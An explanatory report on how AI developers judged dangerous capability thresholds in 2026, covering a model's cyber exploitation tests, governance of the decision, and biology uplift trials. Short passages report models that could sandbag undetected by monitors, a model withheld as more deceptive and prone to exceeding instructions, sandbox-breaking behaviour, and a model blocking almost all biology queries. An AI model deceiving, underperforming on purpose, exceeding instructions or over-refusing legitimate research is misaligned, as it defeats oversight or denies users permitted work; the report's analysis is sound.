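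There is better evidence that Astra's lead over Sol is real. Astra was far ahead on the new flaws and on SRE-Bench, which uses privately developed programs that are unlikely to be in the training data. But the size of the lead on the new flaws is uncertain. OpenAI notes that a 300-turn limit held Sol back, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's published score and 3.4 times the 11.5%.

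Neither version of ExploitBench directly tests the first Critical condition, because the condition requires the model to find unknown flaws and the benchmark gives it a description of the flaw. However, Astra found and used two zero-days while working on the new version's tasks. This was the most relevant result from that version, although OpenAI had not planned to measure it. Sandbox Bench is closer to the definition, and Astra succeeded on ten of its targets and Sol on one.

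### Forty-one hours on a browser

OpenAI also ran longer tests on widely used software, including a browser and the core of an operating system. Its security experts supervised Astra for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents.

Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and wrote a working exploit within 12 hours. In the browser test, it succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that the browser version tested lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

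The browser test satisfies "without human intervention" in any sense that matters for security. The experts did intervene, by giving a second instruction when they noticed the wrong version, but they contributed no ideas about how to attack the browser, and a real attacker would have started with the official release. The evidence for "hardened" is also good, since the final exploit worked on the version that people use.

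The evidence for "many" is weaker. OpenAI describes only two targets in detail, neither of them a power grid or a bank, and does not say how many attempts failed. However, major browsers and operating systems are among the most carefully defended software, so a model that can break into both could probably break into many less protected systems, though OpenAI has not shown this directly.

A model had already found an unknown flaw in a real product. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes how Sol, which OpenAI rated only High, found a way for a malicious app to read and change other apps' files. The line between High and Critical therefore depends on how many systems a model can break into and how well protected they are.

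### Can Irregular and the UK institute both be right?

In tests that Irregular ran in cooperation with OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. It found zero-days in a widely used database system, a browser engine and an up-to-date mobile device, but had no success against fully hardened targets. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, so the flaw Astra found there would not have been enough to take over an ordinary browser.

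OpenAI's experts, by contrast, saw Astra get through the sandbox of the official release. Different testing conditions may explain the different results. Irregular worked without internet access, and its published account gives no time limit or token budget. OpenAI let Astra use the web and a large team of helper agents for 41 hours in total. A longer and better-equipped attempt can succeed where a smaller one fails, as the budget effects on the UK ranges showed.

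Irregular's hardest group also contained only seven challenges, and Astra solved none of them. If these challenges are typical of very hard targets, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 41%, using the exact interval from the previous section. This is evidence that Astra cannot break into most such targets, but it may still be able to break into some.

In the UK institute's later test on Zero Energy, Astra took over a protected network in every completed run, and the institute considered this consistent with OpenAI's designation. An attacker can look for a way around a network's strongest parts but has to defeat a single hardened product's defences directly. A model could therefore succeed on the UK network and still fail against Irregular's fully hardened targets.

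Irregular's failures are most relevant to the definition's first condition, on finding and exploiting flaws in many systems, while Zero Energy is more relevant to the second, on carrying out a whole attack from a general goal. Either condition is enough, so a model could be Critical by meeting only the second.

Astra improved less at evading defences. It scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, close to Sol's 51%, but 100% in simulated network attacks. Zero Energy had no human defenders, so a model with these skills would do better there than against a company with an alert security team.

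The published evidence leaves some doubt about whether Astra met the definition, read strictly. OpenAI was still right to treat it as Critical, because a mistaken Critical rating would cost money and inconvenience some defenders, while a mistaken High rating could leave a dangerous system with too little protection.

OpenAI also had less incentive to read the definition narrowly in September than in February. In February, a narrow reading spared the company extra safeguards. By September it had already built them, and the Critical label did not prevent a release two days later. If the label had ruled out releasing the model at all, OpenAI would have had a much stronger reason to argue about the meaning of "many".

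### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In Astra's case, OpenAI wrote the definition, ran or arranged most of the tests, set the standard for the safeguards and decided that they were sufficient.

The framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which has advantages over a fixed rule. A rule that classified a model as Critical at 90% on ExploitBench would have classified Astra correctly, but partly because the model remembered old flaws. Human reviewers can discount such a score and give more weight to a 41-hour test on a real browser.

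But judgement is hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI says that its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. The system card gives these thresholds for several biology tests but none for the Critical level in cybersecurity. Readers can therefore see that Astra did much better than Sol, but not whether its scores passed a threshold OpenAI had set in advance.

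Outside checks matter most when a company decides that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI's tests found that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing. This adds some uncertainty to the conclusion that Astra is below High in AI self-improvement, although OpenAI did not report that Astra had underperformed in the self-improvement tests. The finding does not weaken the cyber decision, because a model cannot fake a working exploit.

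The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly before the Astra decision. OpenAI denies this. In November the company gave four outside organisations access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They examine the behaviour of OpenAI's models and the quality of its monitoring. This should help show whether the safeguards work, but none of the four has the job of deciding whether a model has reached Critical.

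### Would numbers work better than words?

OpenAI's thresholds for AI research require judgement even when they include a number. A model reaches High if its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, equals giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

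"A fifth of the time" is more precise than "many hardened systems", but someone still has to decide what counts as a generation. This speed measure is OpenAI's lagging indicator, and the company would know it had crossed the threshold only after months of very fast progress. The leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", should give earlier warning, but it also depends on interpretation.

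Substitute tests are easier to score. In one, models must find the causes of 41 real faults in OpenAI's own research experiments. Astra found 32 of them (78%), which is below the company's indicative threshold for High. The test clearly measures how well a model finds faults, but it doesn't measure how well it chooses research questions, which the agents in the CRUX experiment did badly.

In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed basing shared industry thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If p_i is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, then over N tokens

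perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N))

A model that gave each correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity means better predictions. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI regards perplexity as the closest thing it has to an IQ for models.

Using perplexity avoids debate about what "hardened" means, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code, and someone would still have to decide which perplexity is dangerous. Perplexity would be most useful as a trigger for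 closer testing, with people then judging what the model can do.

### Revising the thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called the framework a "living document", and the 2025 revision removed Low and Medium, the lower two of the original four levels. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that these levels had been useful because they let readers place models on a scale from no danger to critical capability. It took the top of that scale to be the point at which a company should stop training and ideally return to an earlier version of the model. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI released a Critical model after adding safeguards.

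Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the new attention to models that misbehave inside the company but was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. It also objected that the framework did not say how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards. That objection became important in September 2026, when OpenAI had to decide whether Astra's safeguards were good enough.

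In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so in time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August and that most of it dated from 2023. OpenAI then classified and released Astra under the existing definition, and no revised version seems to have appeared by early December.

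One advantage of the delay is that OpenAI cannot have adjusted the definition's wording to suit Astra, because it wrote the definition before the test results existed. A revision written after the results carries that risk. But OpenAI also has good reasons to revise the definition, since it now knows much more about what such models can do and where its own security was weak.

OpenAI's newer procedures go beyond capability thresholds. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it reaches customers. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. A capability threshold alone would not have caught this, because the problem was the model's behaviour rather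 than its capabilities.

thezvi also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Shared definitions would make it harder for one company to loosen its thresholds unnoticed, though the three could also loosen them together. When OpenAI does publish its revision, it could apply the old and new definitions to the same test results for Astra. If the model were Critical under the old wording and only High under the new one, readers would know that the threshold had moved.

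## Biology: test scores against trials with people

The main thresholds for biological weapons describe what people can do with a model's help, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking describes what a model can do by itself. A model reaches CB-1, the lower of Anthropic's two levels, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2, the higher level, if it could replace the rare experts whom a team would need to develop a new weapon. OpenAI's High level for biology is similar to CB-1, since a model reaches it by meaningfully helping a novice to cause severe biological harm.

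Testing the model alone can't show whether it has reached such a level. A model may answer questions better than specialists and still be of little use to a beginner who asks the wrong questions or can't recognise bad advice. Testers therefore try to measure *uplift*, the difference in success between people with the model and people with only ordinary resources, such as search engines and textbooks.

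If p₀ is the share of people who succeed without the model and p₁ the share who succeed with it, there are three common ways to state uplift:

- the difference, p₁ − p₀
- the ratio, p₁ / p₀
- the odds ratio, [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of success rates. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a UK study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol. If 10% of people succeed without the model, then 34% succeed with it, or 3.4 times as many. If 50% succeed without it, then 82% succeed with it, or 1.6 times as many.

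### Protections before proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections than any of its earlier models had needed. Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections if a model has reached a capability threshold or if the company has not shown that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but could not rule it out because the model had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on important tests.

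Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an uplift trial that was part of Anthropic's tests in 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Groups this small can reveal only a very large difference, and a good written plan does not show that its author could carry it out.

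OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. The *ChatGPT agent system card* treats the system as High in biology, although OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that it had reached that level. Fortune (2025) reports that the resulting safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review. On one biology test, the agent got 4 out of 10 questions right, compared with 1.5 for the earlier model o3, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. Ten questions are too few to show how much better the agent was, but the result gave OpenAI a reason for concern. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5 in August 2025.

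### The burden of proof, and what a mistake costs

In these two cases, the developer had to show that the model was safe enough to release without extra protections, and uncertainty was a reason to have them. Normally, anyone who wants to restrict a product has to show that it is dangerous.

A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Let q be the probability that the model has reached the threshold, H the harm to expect if it has and there are no protections, e the share of that harm the protections would prevent, and C their cost. The protections are worth having if

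q × e × H > C

If the preventable harm, e × H, is a hundred times the cost, the precaution is justified when q is above 1%. For harm on the scale of an epidemic, the precaution can be right even if most of the models it covers turn out to be below the threshold. But nobody knows q or H with any precision, so someone who assumes a large enough H can use the calculation to justify almost any cost.

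If Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic used computing power and staff time on protections it did not need, and its filters sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Those filters were narrow, but in 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 "with almost all biology queries blocked", according to its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. This made the model almost useless for biologists' work.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the protection equally strong. If so, about two in five of the earlier blocks did not improve safety. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, Opus 5. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2,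 which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions.

Precaution also makes it harder to tell when a model crossed a capability threshold. In May and July 2025, two companies could no longer rule out that their models had crossed one, but neither had documented a novice doing something that had been impossible before. Anthropic kept the option of relaxing the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, nevertheless praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence.

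### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The research organisation Active Site was already testing novices in a real laboratory when OpenAI made its decision. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. It had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Earlier public trials of this kind had involved at most ten people.

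An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with AI models and 76 to a group with only the internet. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For the second group, the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment, then 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

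The five tasks were harmless but resembled the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes accurately, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless laboratory virus and measure RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

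The main measure, registered in advance, was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without a model is 6.6%, the data are compatible with a rate between about 2% and 17% with one.

The models may have helped with individual steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.059), even in a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. The difference was significant among participants who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%), but excluding dropouts makes the two groups less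 comparable.

Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. They also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the interval around that estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62, and they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

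### Fifty-seven novices at a computer

A second study, which involved no laboratory work, found a much larger benefit for novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered the shorter questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks, usually one each, in one of the two conditions.

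Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about 3.4-fold. The abstract describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 27.7% with AI models and 5.1% without, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and only ten novices answered the shorter questions, so this does not show that a beginner with a chatbot is generally as good as an expert.

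The benefit disappeared on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with models and 58% without. A plausible reason is that everyone had received the key scientific paper, so the models could not help by finding it. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

### Why the results differ

| Measure | Without models | With models | Difference | Ratio |
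|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
| Laboratory, cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 points | 1.25 |
| Computer tasks, overall | about 5% | over 17% | about +12 points | about 3.4 |
| Computer tasks, virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points | 5.4 |

The gap between the studies depends partly on whether improvement is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Success rates rose by a similar number of percentage points in cell culture and the computer tasks, but the ratio is much larger for the computer tasks because so few people got them right without help.

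Practical skill is the most obvious difference, but a lack of it does not explain the trial's result very well. A text description of healthy cells is a poor substitute for seeing them, and both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. However, over half of the novices without AI managed cell culture, which researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on know-how that beginners usually learn from a mentor.

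The models did worse where they should have been most useful. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from Active Site's trial. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to work out which pieces to use, a task they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. But many had requested several, and in their last attempt 27 people used the wrong ones and another four used the wrong assembly method.

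This left 29 people whose attempt could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the practical part was therefore up to 41%, rather than 21% (12 of 56). The people who chose correctly may have been better in the laboratory, so the others might not have reached 41% with the right pieces. Even so, wrong advice from the models seems to have been a substantial part of the problem.

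Novices also struggled to use the models effectively. In the laboratory study, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. In the computer study, models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, a model alone scored 49%, while assisted novices scored 25%. Some participants in that study had experience testing language models, so ordinary beginners might have done even worse.

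Both studies used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the models' age cannot explain why the results differ. It does limit how far either study's results apply to current models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the transcripts, and that the older models handled badly written questions much less well than the newer ones. A new trial could therefore show more uplift, though better advice may not improve people's results in the laboratory.

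Finally, the laboratory trial had less statistical power, meaning a smaller chance of detecting a real effect. The researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and 153 participants would have been enough to detect that gap. But only nine people completed the core tasks. At the observed success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

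Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that there was probably no large effect. This is fair if "large" means the jump to 40% that the researchers planned for. But the models could have doubled novices' underlying success rate, and a trial of this size would miss an effect like that more than half the time.

### By the time the result arrives

Participants in the laboratory trial got access to GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, with four days left. They had done most of their work with older models. Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session.

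In an account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers counts four new frontier models during the eight weeks. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they cannot wait for a trial of this length. Preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of a major biology benchmark. The organiser describes finding skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than the cost.

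The article proposes running such trials every six months or so to check whether faster tests still predict what people can do. Each new model would still take the faster tests before release. If each trial took as long as Active Site's from first session to publication, the newest result would describe people using models from 8 to 14 months earlier. That delay may be tolerable if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, but such late results offer little protection if the developer has published the weights.

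The trial did give later ones a baseline. Before it, experts disagreed about how many novices could complete such work without AI. On average, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without models and 27% with them, and both predictions were too high. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought the risk of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future study found fivefold uplift. With a baseline of 6.6%, fivefold uplift would mean that a third of novices succeeded.

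### From novices to expert teams

Anthropic's decisions in 2026 were mostly about the higher threshold, CB-2.

| Month in 2026 | Model | CB-1 (known weapons) | CB-2 (new weapons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as reached | Not reached, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Judged to be reached | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" |
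| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | — | Not reached |

In June Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. In July it was still only treating Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but in September it judged that Mythos 5.1 had them. This may be only a change of wording. If not, Anthropic moved from taking a precaution to finding that a model had the capabilities more than a year after it first applied the protections.

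CB-2 calls for trials with experts, who are harder to recruit than students. Success is also harder to define when the task is to invent something. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare-earth elements. thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

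If 16 hours is two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the model made the teams about 7.5 times as fast. But the graders had to imagine how the work would have gone without the model, and so did the participants when they said what they could not have done. A control group without the model would be better evidence. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which supports the decision that the model was below CB-2. Anthropic also found that the model often misjudged how new an idea was or which technical details mattered.

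thezvi agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it, and doubts that this method would catch a sudden improvement in advance. Without a figure fixed beforehand, each model can be somewhat better than the last and still be "not yet" at the threshold. Anthropic has in any case moved away from yes-or-no thresholds. *Section 2*, a summary of the company's assessment of Mythos Preview, describes a policy from February 2026 that puts more weight on overall assessments of risk.

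### Added risk, and the cost of waiting for it

CSIS argues that evaluators should measure how much risk a model adds beyond the tools people already have. This added risk depends on who is using the model. A novice may lack knowledge, equipment and practice, and a model mainly supplies knowledge. A well-equipped laboratory may need only one piece of specialist advice, so the same model could be more dangerous there. CSIS therefore recommends separate comparisons for novices, experts, organisations and states, each with and without the model. None of these comparisons would fully cover models that direct robotic laboratories themselves, as GPT-5 did at Ginkgo.

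Measuring added risk helps prevent false alarms. Active Site's trial led several people to lower their estimates of the danger, which more benchmark testing would not have done. Measuring added risk also helps show where safeguards are needed. If a model mainly helps people write plans, checks on who can order synthetic DNA may do more good than blocking textbook questions.

However, the existing tools keep improving. Suppose each new generation of models makes novices 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the one before. If testers give the control group the previous model, the effect will be small every time, and a trial the size of Active Site's would usually miss it. After five generations, though, novices would be about 2.5 times as likely to succeed as they were at the start. Testers therefore need one control group with current tools, to measure what the new model adds, and another with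 no AI, to measure the total gain.

The stronger objection is that this kind of evidence comes too late. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience for security. The internet group's results support them in part. More than half of its members learned to grow cells, but very few completed all the core tasks. Zhang and colleagues want developers to show that a model does not make dangerous biology easier, or else to strengthen its safeguards before making it widely available. In their study, 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty with the existing safeguards. People may not report every refusal, but this figure suggests that the safeguards were not much of an obstacle.

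The METR article argues for more trials, but it also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. Filters take months to develop, and using them early reveals which harmless questions they block. The article recommends deciding in advance which trial results would require a company to put its safeguards into full effect. Companies could likewise decide which reassuring results would lead them to relax those safeguards.
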